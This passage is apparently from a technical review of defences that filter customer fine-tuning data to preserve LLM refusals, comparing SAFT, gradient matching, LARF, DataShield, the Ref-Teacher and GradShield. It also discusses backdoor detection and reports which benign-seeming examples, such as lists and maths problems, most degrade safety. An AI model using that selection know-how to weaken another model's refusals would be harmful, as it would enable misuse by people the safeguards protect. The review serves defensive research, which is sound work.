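The definition of the score is enough to show when it should succeed, though the following calculation is not in Choi and colleagues' paper. Suppose that the centres of the harmful and benign examples lie a distance Δ apart along v₁, and that a share λ of the file is harmful. The average of the whole file then lies λΔ from the benign centre and (1 − λ)Δ from the harmful one. After centring and squaring, the scores at the two centres are

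harmful: (1 − λ)²Δ²  benign: λ²Δ²

and their ratio is ((1 − λ)/λ)², whatever the size of Δ. Harmful examples score higher only because they are in the minority, which leaves them further from the average. At λ = 0.5 the two centres score the same. Above that, the benign examples have the higher scores, and the filter deletes them first.

Real clusters overlap, so the ratio makes the filter look better than it is. The table also gives the AUROC for two bell-shaped clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1 along v₁, whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The last column gives the variance that the gap between the clusters adds, λ(1 − λ)Δ².

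| λ | Ratio of the scores | AUROC | Variance added by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,801 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

Without the squaring, the AUROC would be 0.92 in every row, provided that we knew whether v₁ or −v₁ pointed toward the harmful examples. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so both are equally correct. The labelled examples could probably show which one to use, so it is a little odd to discard the sign.

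All of this assumes that v₁ points from the benign examples towards the harmful ones. It does so only if the file spreads more in that direction than in any other. If σ² is the variance inside each cluster along the harmfulness direction, and σ_t² is the variance along some unrelated direction such as topic, the condition is

σ² + λ(1 − λ)Δ² > σ_t²

In the table's example at λ = 0.1, the left side is 1.36, so a topic whose standard deviation is 17% larger than the clusters' is enough to determine the first singular vector. At λ = 0.01, 2% is enough. A small share of harmful examples therefore makes the score sharper once the filter has the right direction, but makes that direction harder to find.

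The same arithmetic causes problems for ordinary files that mix tasks. If 85% of an upload is dialogue summaries and 15% is code, the first singular vector may well point from one group to the other. The centre of the code examples would then score 32 times as high as the centre of the summaries, and the filter would delete the customer's code.

An older result puts a firmer condition on the gap. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same squared projection to find poisoned images in the training data of an image classifier. They proved that the method can separate the two groups when

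(distance between the centres)² ≥ 6σ²/λ

where λ is the poisoned share, which must be below a half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The distance has to be at least 4.5σ at λ = 0.3, 7.7σ at λ = 0.1 and 24.5σ at λ = 0.01. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant, so a smaller gap may do.

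It did work on their images. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, the backdoor succeeded at most about one percentage point more often than in a classifier trained on clean data. But they had two advantages that SAFT lacks. They first trained the network on the poisoned data, so it learned to amplify the backdoor's signal, which was too weak to detect in the raw images. They also searched each class of images separately, so the difference between a cat and an aeroplane could not become the first singular vector. SAFT uses activations from a model that has not yet been trained on the customer's file, and it pools all the data in that file.

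### When something else comes first

No one seems to have measured how often SAFT's singular vectors capture a property other than harmfulness on varied customer files, but tests of the same mathematics in other settings have been discouraging.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to label as positive or negative. For each review they computed the difference between the activations for the two possible labels, then found the first principal component of these differences. It sorted the reviews by sentiment quite well. Then they added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of every prompt. The first component now sorted the prompts by that word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Adding a sentence with the opinion of a character called Alice had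 much the same effect. Their plots still show sentiment in the activations, but less prominently than the distraction. They were looking for what a model knows, not for harmful data, but the method can fail in the same way in both cases because it picks whatever varies most.

The share of unusual examples also matters. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appears. They ran a principal component analysis on a mix of ordinary harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts containing the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were ten. By the formula above, reducing the triggered prompts from a third of the data to under 2% cuts the variance that the gap adds by a factor of about 14.

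*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts from the activations of two Gemma models. The first principal component had an average AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.942 for the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which requires labels. The principal component had the advantage of being computed only from examples that contained the concept, though Wu and colleagues found that using the whole set made no significant difference. Zhong and Raghunathan point to another of the benchmark's results, in which the component's F1 score (an average of precision and recall) fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when only 1% of the examples contained the concept. Flagging every example would score only slightly lower, at 0.667 and about 0.02 respectively, so most of the drop comes from the concept being rarer.

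A defender can keep the upload from influencing the direction by computing the direction from other data. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computes the first principal component from 200 safe prompts alone, so λ doesn't affect it. The detector measures the angle between a new prompt's activation and this component, and flags the prompt if the angle would be unusual for a safe one. On six versions of two small Qwen models, including two whose ability to refuse had been removed, the detector's AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964.

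These figures are much higher than SAFT's, but the test was easier. All the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the safe ones from another, so the detector may partly recognise the source, as SEAL's ranker may have done. It also judged single prompts, not training pairs. Llorente-Saguer reports that harmful prompts lay at a wider angle than safe ones in one model family (1.80 radians against 1.17) and at a narrower angle in the other (1.34 against 1.82), and interprets this reversal as a difference in geometry. The reversal may only reflect the arbitrary sign of the principal component. Flipping the component for the second family would change its angles to 1.80 and 1.32, close to the first family's. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume that a large projection always means harm. The detector avoids this assumption by flagging unusually wide or narrow angles.

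### What the tests found

Choi and colleagues made files of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B on them with LoRA for four epochs. The table gives the harmfulness score (here the percentage of harmful answers) for Llama-2, averaged over three runs. For random removal, they deleted as many examples as SAFT did, chosen at random.

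| λ | No filter | Random removal | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 0.15 | 37.3% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.20 | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 0.25 | 39.9% | 37.9% | 28.8% |
| 0.30 | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

SAFT lowered the score at every λ, and on Vicuna too. The largest relative reduction was 27.8%, at λ = 0.25. Part of the reduction comes from training on less data, but the random removals show that this part is only 2.0 of the 11.1 points at λ = 0.25. Asking Llama-2 whether each example was harmful helped little or not at all. Across the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails, SAFT reduced harmful answers the most, by nearly half, for controversial politics and for terrorism and organised crime, and the least for violations of privacy.

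Helpfulness hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that a customer would lose nothing. The reference answers used to measure helpfulness also come from BeaverTails, and these runs included no separate task on which performance could have dropped.

A second test used 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which the share of harmful examples was unknown, and still set the threshold with labelled examples from BeaverTails. The harmfulness score was 18.7% without a filter, 16.3% with random removal and 14.8% with SAFT. Here, random removal alone achieved more than half of SAFT's reduction, so the threshold or the direction seems to have suited the new data less well.

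The filter's quality also depends on which layer's activations it uses. In Llama-2, AUROC rose from the first layers to the middle ones, peaked around the 15th, and then fell slightly. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares examples with labelled harmful and safe ones, also uses a middle layer, the 13th, for Llama 3.

The number of singular vectors made a larger difference. These results are for λ = 0.3, where flagging examples at random would give a precision of 30%.

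| Singular vectors (k) | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 0.671 | 47.1% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 0.666 | 43.3% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 0.599 | 36.9% | 73.8% |
| 16 | 0.579 | 34.9% | 79.2% |
| 32 | 0.593 | 37.9% | 62.4% |

Using one singular vector worked best here, and Choi and colleagues report the same for every other λ. They conclude that a few directions capture the harmful examples. That seems right for BeaverTails, where almost every question is provocative and the benign and harmful pairs share much of their style, so the examples vary less in other ways that could determine the first vector. It might not hold for more varied data, such as customer emails.

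Even with one vector, the AUROC is a modest 0.687. The earlier calculation gives about this value for clusters two standard deviations apart. If that explains the result, dropping the square would help a lot. But v₁ could also partly reflect something else, or the AUROC could be low because the score barely depends on the answers. The AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A provider can make the filter stricter or more lenient by multiplying τ by 1 plus a "steer rate". Positive rates (5%, 7% and 20%) removed fewer examples with higher precision, while negative rates removed more examples and caught more of the harmful ones. The strictest setting lowered the harmfulness score to 26.3%, from 29.6% at the usual threshold, but discarded more than half of the file. Choi and colleagues do not report results for removing the same amount of data at random. Deleting a third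 of the data at random already lowers the score by a few points, so much of the stricter threshold's benefit may come from the smaller file.

### How a poor filter beat perfect labels

At λ = 0.3, SAFT's harmfulness score is 29.6%, lower than the 32.0% that Choi and colleagues got by removing every example labelled harmful. This is strange because SAFT misses two in five harmful examples.

We can roughly reconstruct what SAFT left in the file. In all six rows of the last table, the recall is a whole number divided by 900, which is the number of harmful examples in a file of 3,000 at λ = 0.3. The rates were therefore almost certainly measured on the training file itself. With k = 1, the filter flagged 982 examples, 530 harmful and 452 benign. Of the 2,018 examples left, 370 (18%) were harmful. The main run probably used k = 1, but the harmful share would still be 15% with k = 4.

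Choi and colleagues' explanation is that some examples labelled benign also damage safety, and that SAFT removes those too. Chance can't be ruled out, because they give no spread for the run with perfect labels, but SAFT's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a difference of 2.4 is probably real. SAFT also left a smaller training set, but that should account for only about 0.3 points of the difference, because with k = 1 it deleted only 82 more examples than the perfect labels did, and randomly removing about 980 examples lowered the score by 3.4 points.

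The random removals offer a better test, because they leave the harmful share unchanged. At λ = 0.15 and 0.20, on either side of SAFT's 18%, they gave 35.1% and 37.6%. SAFT's remaining file had a similar share of harmful labels and gave 29.6%. At least five points of the improvement must come from which examples stayed, beyond how many of them carry a harmful label. The harmful examples that SAFT missed may have been mild, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because filtering with perfect labels removed the mild ones too and still did worse. Unless the difference is chance, some of the 452 deleted benign examples must have been making the model more harmful.

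The way BeaverTails was built makes this quite believable. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot and had Alpaca-7B, a model with little safety training, answer each of them several times. The label applies to the question and answer together, and a pair counts as safe if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. So the "benign" part of SAFT's files consists largely of answers to provocative questions, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Training on such pairs may teach a model to answer such questions, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that random safe examples from BeaverTails can make a model less safe.

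The labels are also noisy. In the larger version of the dataset, Ji and colleagues' annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe. If two annotators err independently and equally often, that agreement rate means each is wrong about 10% of the time, and around one in eight pairs that a single annotator calls safe would be harmful. Several annotators judged each pair in that version, which should reduce the error, but only one judged each pair in the smaller version. So even "perfect" filtering by these labels may leave a fair number of harmful pairs behind.

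SAFT uses only the question, which could be an advantage on such data. It removes the pairs with the most dangerous-looking questions however their answers are labelled, including mislabelled pairs and harmless answers that still train the model to comply. It would also remove good refusals of those questions, which should make the model less safe. Nobody has counted how many of the 452 were refusals.

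A simple, direct test would be to train one model on the benign examples that SAFT kept and another on an equally large random sample of all the benign examples. If Choi and colleagues' explanation is right, the first model should be clearly safer. They did not report such a test, so the explanation remains likely but unproven. It also depends on the unusual make-up of BeaverTails. In a file of mathematics problems or customer calls, few benign examples answer provocative questions, so if a filter wrongly deleted 452 of 2,100, more than a fifth, the customer would mostly lose useful data.

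## Comparing each example with known harmful and safe ones

SAFT takes its direction from the customer's file, so it may sort the examples by topic. A provider with some labelled examples can instead fix the direction before seeing the file. The provider collects harmful requests with compliant answers, and usually the same requests with refusals, then measures which set each new example resembles more. The filter can also look for examples that weaken refusals without containing anything harmful.

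### Matching activations and gradients

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced this approach in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They asked whether a small part of an ordinary dataset, such as Alpaca or Dolly, causes most of the damage to refusals, and tried two ways of finding that part.

Representation matching takes the model's final activation at the last token of each answer and picks the benign examples whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to that of a known harmful example.

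Gradient matching compares the changes that examples would make to the weights. It uses the same dot product of gradients that shows whether customer data and safety examples conflict. If the gradients of a benign and a harmful example point the same way, training on the benign one makes the harmful answer more probable, whatever the benign example is about. He and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length, because short answers otherwise ranked too high. They use only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually reveal whether it is a refusal. They average the gradients of ten harmful examples to get g_harm, average those of safe answers to the same ten requests to get g_safe, and score a benign example z, with gradient g(z), by

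score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

To test the two methods, they used keywords to remove harmful entries and refusals from the datasets, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples that each method ranked highest. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that got a 5, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
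|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples from representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples from gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful pairs gave an ASR of 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also harmed other models. The Alpaca selections did about as much damage to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat as to the 7B model, and the Dolly selections did more (63.1% with representation matching and 64.3% with gradient matching). The Alpaca selections had a weaker effect on other model families. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 57.0% with representation matching and 43.3% with gradient matching, against 25.9% for random examples.

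### Why the score needs safe references too

He and colleagues also ranked the examples by similarity to the harmful references alone, then trained on the 100 most similar and the 100 least similar.

| Gradient score | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful references only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

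Without the safe references, the examples least similar to the harmful ones did more damage than the most similar ones. He and colleagues suspect that other factors affect the one-sided score, and rearranging the two-sided formula suggests what they might be:

score(z) = g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe)

A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have a lot in common, such as the request, the language and the chat format. Subtracting an example's similarity to the safe references from its similarity to the harmful ones cancels most of this and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful references and 0.32 to the safe ones, and another has 0.10 and −0.05. The first example ranks higher when only the harmful references are used. With both, the scores are −0.02 and 0.15, so the second ranks higher.

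This may also explain a failure of representation matching, which used only harmful references. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it ranked examples in the wrong order, with an ASR of 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom 100. He and colleagues conclude that gradients are more reliable than activations because they describe the change in the weights. But their test used safe references only with gradients, so the lack of safe references could be why activations did worse. Later filters that compare activations with both harmful and safe references have done well.

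The reference set can't be too small. In one trial, the ASR for the top-ranked Alpaca examples was 54.8% with ten harmful references but 17.1% with five. The subject of the references also affects the results. He and colleagues used references about illegal activities in their main tests, and when they used hate speech instead, the ASR for the top 100 examples was 40.2%.

### What the damaging examples look like

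Most of the top-ranked examples look harmless. Representation matching picked Alpaca requests such as one for five ways to motivate yourself, all answered with lists. Gradient matching's top 100 included 45 requests for a list. When the reference examples were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

He and colleagues tested whether these formats were harmful in themselves. Training on 100 randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39.4%, and 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the best evidence that format matters, because the requests stayed the same. One possible reason is that safety training depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. Training on answers that open with "1." may make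 the model less likely to open with an apology.

Other filters flag similar data. The examples that *DataShield* ranks as riskiest in Dolly are mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while classifying text and extracting facts from a passage rank as safe. But one of the riskiest examples does give questionable advice, explaining how to fake a fever to skip school.

### Choosing the layer

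Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF) uses activations with both kinds of reference, and looks for the layer with the most influence on refusals. Li and colleagues wrote 110 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a request about how to kill time, because a small change to the model can tip these between an answer and a refusal. The search then goes as follows:

1. The program multiplies the weights of one layer by 1 + α and counts how many of the 110 requests the model refuses.
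2. It multiplies the original weights by 1 − α instead and counts again.
3. It divides the difference between the counts by α, and keeps the larger result for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2.
4. It repeats this for every layer from the 11th onwards and chooses the layer with the highest value.

For Llama 3, the 13th layer had the best value, 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2.

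The references are 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, with answers from an uncensored model and with refusals. LARF averages the activations at the end of the answers in each set and scores a new example by

score = cos(h, unsafe average) − cos(h, safe average)

where h is the example's own activation. This is DataRx's refusal score with the sign reversed, computed at one layer instead of all of them.

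When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest LARF scores, its attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39%. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples, 12.5% with examples selected by He and colleagues' gradient matching, and 0% with the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. On Llama 3, LARF and gradient matching gave almost equal rates, 35.5% and 35.0%. Scoring all of Alpaca with LARF took half an hour on one GPU, while computing the gradients for gradient matching took three hours on four.

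These comparisons don't hold the amount of text constant. The answers in LARF's top 1,000 examples for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the bottom 1,000. Some of the extra damage may come from training on two and a half times as much text. But length can't explain why the bottom 1,000 left the model safer than it was before training. One possible explanation is that Alpaca contains some refusals, which LARF would rank near the bottom.

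### Comparing the dataset's answer with the model's own

A compliant answer teaches a model little if the model would have complied anyway. *DataShield* therefore measures how far each example would move the model towards compliance. Zhang and colleagues start with 100 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' collection, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. The compliance direction at layer l is

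v = average activation over compliant answers − average activation over refusals

where each answer's activation is itself an average over its tokens. To choose the layer, they project the reference answers onto v and compute

(variation between the two groups) / (variation between the groups + variation within them)

The value is close to 1 when the compliant answers and the refusals form two tight, well-separated groups. Zhang and colleagues pick the layer with the highest value, which is the 14th for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 19th for Qwen2.5. LARF uses the 13th layer for both Llama models and the 18th for Qwen2.5. It reads the output of its chosen layer, so the constant difference of one may only reflect how the two teams number the layers, in which case two quite different searches selected the same layer in each model.

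The score of an example is then

shift = (h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

with v scaled to length 1. Suppose the dataset's answer to one question projects to 3.0 and the model's own answer to 2.8, while for another question the values are 1.5 and −1.0. The shifts are 0.2 and 2.5. The second example ranks as riskier, even though its answer is the less compliant of the two, because it asks for a bigger change.

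Generating an answer to every request is slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace h(model's own answer) with the activation at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything. They justify this with a correlation above 0.9 between the average shift of a set of answers and GPT-4's rating of how compliant those answers are. But the sets included outright refusals and outright acceptances, which are easy to tell apart, so the correlation is weak evidence that the shortcut ranks the examples within Alpaca correctly.

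The training results are better evidence. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench after training on each filter's 1,000 highest-ranked examples and, separately, on its 1,000 lowest-ranked examples.

| Model and dataset | Random | Gradient matching | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 29.5%, 6.5% | 32.0%, 1.0% | 51.5%, 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 14.0% | 16.5%, 0.5% | 30.0%, 0.0% | 32.0%, 0.0% |
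| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.0% | 16.5%, 3.5% | 24.5%, 0.5% | 23.5%, 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 20.0% | 85.0%, 43.0% | 86.0%, 3.5% | 86.5%, 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 13.0% | 73.5%, 27.0% | 77.0%, 2.5% | 85.0%, 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 10.5% | 77.5%, 36.0% | 78.5%, 9.5% | 88.0%, 8.5% |

DataShield usually found the most damaging examples, but its lead over LARF was often small. Both were much better than gradient matching at finding safe examples in Dolly.

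Some of the published numbers may be unreliable. Li and colleagues got 36% to 51% from random samples of Dolly, so the random column here may be too low. The two papers also give opposite HarmBench figures for the original Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (9.5% and 3.5% in one, 3.5% and 9.5% in the other), perhaps because one team swapped the labels. Li and colleagues report exactly the same ASR for SEAL's top and bottom examples in each of the 18 comparisons, which is almost certainly a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' tables repeat most of those figures, so neither paper is a fair test of SEAL.

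### From finding bad examples to protecting a model

Training a model on the flagged examples shows that a filter can find harmful data. Deleting those examples may still not protect the model, because the rest of the file could do enough harm on its own.

Suppose a file has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 each push the model towards compliance by 5 units and the other 9,000 by 1 unit each. Training on the 1,000 worst examples pushes the model five times as far as training on 1,000 of the others, so the filter looks excellent in that comparison. But the whole file pushes by 14,000 units, and deleting the worst 1,000 examples still leaves 9,000 units. If 6,000 units are enough to make the model's refusals collapse, they will still collapse after the deletion.

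Training on only the lowest-ranked examples doesn't test deletion, since it keeps a tiny part of the file. He and colleagues kept 100 GSM8K problems out of several thousand, a cut that a customer would be unlikely to accept. Training on the 100 lowest-ranked problems gave an ASR of 19.4%, against 41.0% for a random 100. Accuracy on the mathematics test was 18.4% before training, 19.2% after training on the low-ranked problems and 21.0% after training on random ones, though differences this small could be due to chance.

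Zhang and colleagues ran the more useful test. They took 10,000 examples from each dataset, deleted the 2,000 that each filter ranked riskiest, and trained on the rest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Original model | No filter | Gradient matching | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
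| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 52.00% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 78.50% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 71.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 56.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

Deletion helped in every row, and on Alpaca DataShield prevented more than half of the damage. On Dolly, all three models still complied with about half of the requests or more. The score had separated Dolly's examples into sets with an ASR of 86.5% and 0% on HarmBench, but using it to delete a fifth of the data did not keep Llama 3 safe. The damage seems to come from many more of Dolly's examples than the worst 2,000.

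This table has no control with randomly deleted examples, so a little of the benefit may come from training on less data. It also probably contains a copying error, because the gradient-matching results for Llama 3 on Dolly are identical to the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on all three sets of harmful requests.

Li and colleagues did include a random control, and found smaller gains. They deleted 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics. Compared with random deletion, LARF lowered the ASR by at most six percentage points, for instance from 28.00% to 22.00% for Llama 3 on code. On mathematics it made almost no difference. Task scores stayed within about one point of the random control. With larger models trained on the medical questions, the ASR fell from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B but only from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama-3-70B. Li and colleagues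 accept that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety. Filtering by gradients instead of activations has a similar limit. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a newer gradient score to delete a fifth of a dataset of 939,343 examples. Their score beat He and colleagues' but still left much of the risk.

### Filtering requests with a refusal feature

Deletion works far better when the harm comes from openly harmful pairs and the filter catches nearly all of them. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, built a filter for this case. They train a separate model, the Ref-Teacher, on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. From its activations at the last token of each request, they compute the refusal feature:

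R = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

An extra term in the training loss pushes the cosine between R and each harmful request towards 1, and the cosine for harmless requests towards −1. This training creates some of the separation that the filter needs, whereas LARF and DataShield use the model as it is. The program recomputes R at intervals because the activations change as the teacher learns. After training, the program uses the teacher to compute the cosine for each request in the customer's file, and deletes every example whose cosine is above a threshold.

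The provider fine-tunes a base model, which has had no safety training, on the remaining examples and an equal number of safety examples. For the safety examples, the base model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of a single fixed refusal. Ham and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 customer examples, a mix of math problems and harmful pairs from BeaverTails. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

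| λ | Safety-trained model, no filter | Safety-trained model, text filter | Base model with safety examples, no teacher | Base model with safety examples and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 16.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 57.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 71.3% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 0.9% |

Deleting the harmful pairs kept the model safe even when they made up half the file. But the text filter, a version of Llama Guard tuned on BeaverTails and Alpaca, did nearly as well as the teacher. At λ = 0.1, the safety examples alone produced most of the reduction. The full method's clearest advantage was in mathematics, where its accuracy averaged 47.0%, against 41.3% for the safety-trained model with the text filter.

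The teacher identified at least 99.9% of the harmful requests from BeaverTails. The harmful requests it was trained on also came from BeaverTails, though Ham and colleagues kept the two sets separate. It was less reliable on requests from other sources, and an off-the-shelf Llama Guard did better on one set of harmful requests. The teacher also misclassified 23% of the harmless general instructions from AlpacaEval as harmful. At that rate, in a file of 1,000 examples with λ = 0.1, it would delete about 207 good examples to remove 100 bad ones. The model still did well on AlpacaEval, so losing good examples may matter less than it seems, at least for general instructions.

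Like SAFT, the Ref-Teacher uses only the request, so it deletes good refusals along with compliant answers. It also has no basis for flagging a list of tips for saving money, which LARF and DataShield might catch.

### A test on speech

Spoken data can be used to test whether distance from harmful content also protects models that don't work only with text. A recording can resemble a harmful request in its words or in its sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) measures both kinds of resemblance, using one outside model to compare the meaning of transcripts and another to compare voices and recording conditions. The score uses only the distance from a harmless recording to the nearest harmful one.

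One study fine-tuned three audio models on spoken questions and answers, then asked them 520 harmful questions aloud. Kimi-Audio's attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6% before training, 5.4% after training on a random quarter of the data, and 87.1% after training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. Qwen2.5-Omni's ASR was higher after training on the data closest in sound to harmful requests (23.5%) than on the data closest in meaning (9.4%). For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings that sounded most like harmful ones lowered the ASR. So a distance measure that finds dangerous data for one model may not find it for another.

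Roh and colleagues then kept only the recordings farthest in meaning from harmful requests. Keeping the farthest 75% means deleting the nearest 25%, so this directly tests removal.

| Model | Original model | Random 75% | Farthest 75% | Farthest 50% | Farthest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 24.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 32.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
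| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 11.0% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 5.2% |

The first two models ended up safer than they started. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe at every setting, although training on the farthest 75% of examples did much less damage than training on a random 75%. On a second set of harmful questions, its ASR rose from 3.4% to at least 17% whichever share Roh and colleagues kept, and Kimi-Audio also got worse at one setting. They think that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of spoken requests are so fragile that almost any fine-tuning disturbs them. If they are right, no choice of training examples would be enough for that model. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests, added when the model was in use, brought its ASR on the 520 questions back to nearly zero.

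## Scoring examples by their gradients

In the speech tests, recordings that resembled harmful requests did far more damage to some models than to others. An example's wording and activations show what it resembles, but this is only indirect evidence of how training on it will affect a model. Its gradient, the change that training would make to the weights, is more direct evidence. Two filters from 2026 go further than He and colleagues' gradient matching: GradShield derives its score from the effect of deleting an example, and SimpleLoRIF makes gradients efficient enough to use on a dataset of nearly a million examples.

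### The first-order rule

Let S be a score that is high when the model behaves safely, and let ∇S be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise S fastest. Training on an example with gradient g moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

S(θ − ηg) ≈ S(θ) − η · (g · ∇S)

so an example with a large positive dot product g · ∇S lowers safety. Suppose a model had only two weights, with ∇S = (3, 1) and η = 0.01. An example with gradient (2, −1) has a dot product of 5, so training on it lowers S by about 0.05. An example with gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of 0 and leaves S almost unchanged, although it moves the weights further.

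Some activation filters are rough versions of this rule. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect of a training step on the model's activations along a chosen direction v. It then drops the matrices that link the weights to the activations and replaces the remaining gradient with a difference between activations. The result is the shift that DataShield computes. Computing this shift took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for a full gradient method. But the dropped matrices record how far two texts depend on the same weights, so the faster score loses some of the information in the gradients.

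### GradShield's leave-one-out score

The surest way to find out what an example does is to train the model with it and without it. Hu and colleagues define the harmfulness of example x in this way:

harm(x) = E[safety after training without x] − E[safety after training on the whole file]

where E is the average over everything random in training, such as the order of the examples. For a file of 1,100 examples, this would take more than 1,100 training runs, and several times that to average out the randomness. Hu and colleagues prove that

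harm(x) = η · E[G(x) · ∇S] + O(nη²)

where G(x) is the update that the training program computes from the gradient of x, n is the number of training steps, and the average now runs over the weights that the model passes through during fine-tuning.

The proof compares two runs that are identical except that one has x inserted at a random point. The step on x changes S by about −η · G(x) · ∇S. Every later step then starts from slightly different weights. Both that difference and the effect of each step are proportional to η, so each later step adds a discrepancy of order η². There are at most n later steps, which gives the last term.

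The theorem assumes that S is differentiable, that the learning rate is constant and small, and that the updates never exceed some fixed size. The last term is negligible only if nη is small. Hu and colleagues' main runs had about 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so nη was only about 0.04. The term could still matter, because the O notation omits a constant that grows with the curvature of S and the loss. Refusals can collapse within 10 to 25 steps, which suggests that the curvature is high. The theorem is a good reason to try the score, but it doesn't establish how accurate the score will be in a real run.

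Hu and colleagues compute the score only once, using the model's weights before fine-tuning. This departs from the theorem's average but avoids a problem with the exact definition. If ten harmful examples are enough to make a model stop refusing and the file has 100, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so all 100 would score near zero under the exact definition. Before fine-tuning, the model still refuses, so each harmful example has its full effect on the score.

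### One word in place of a safety test

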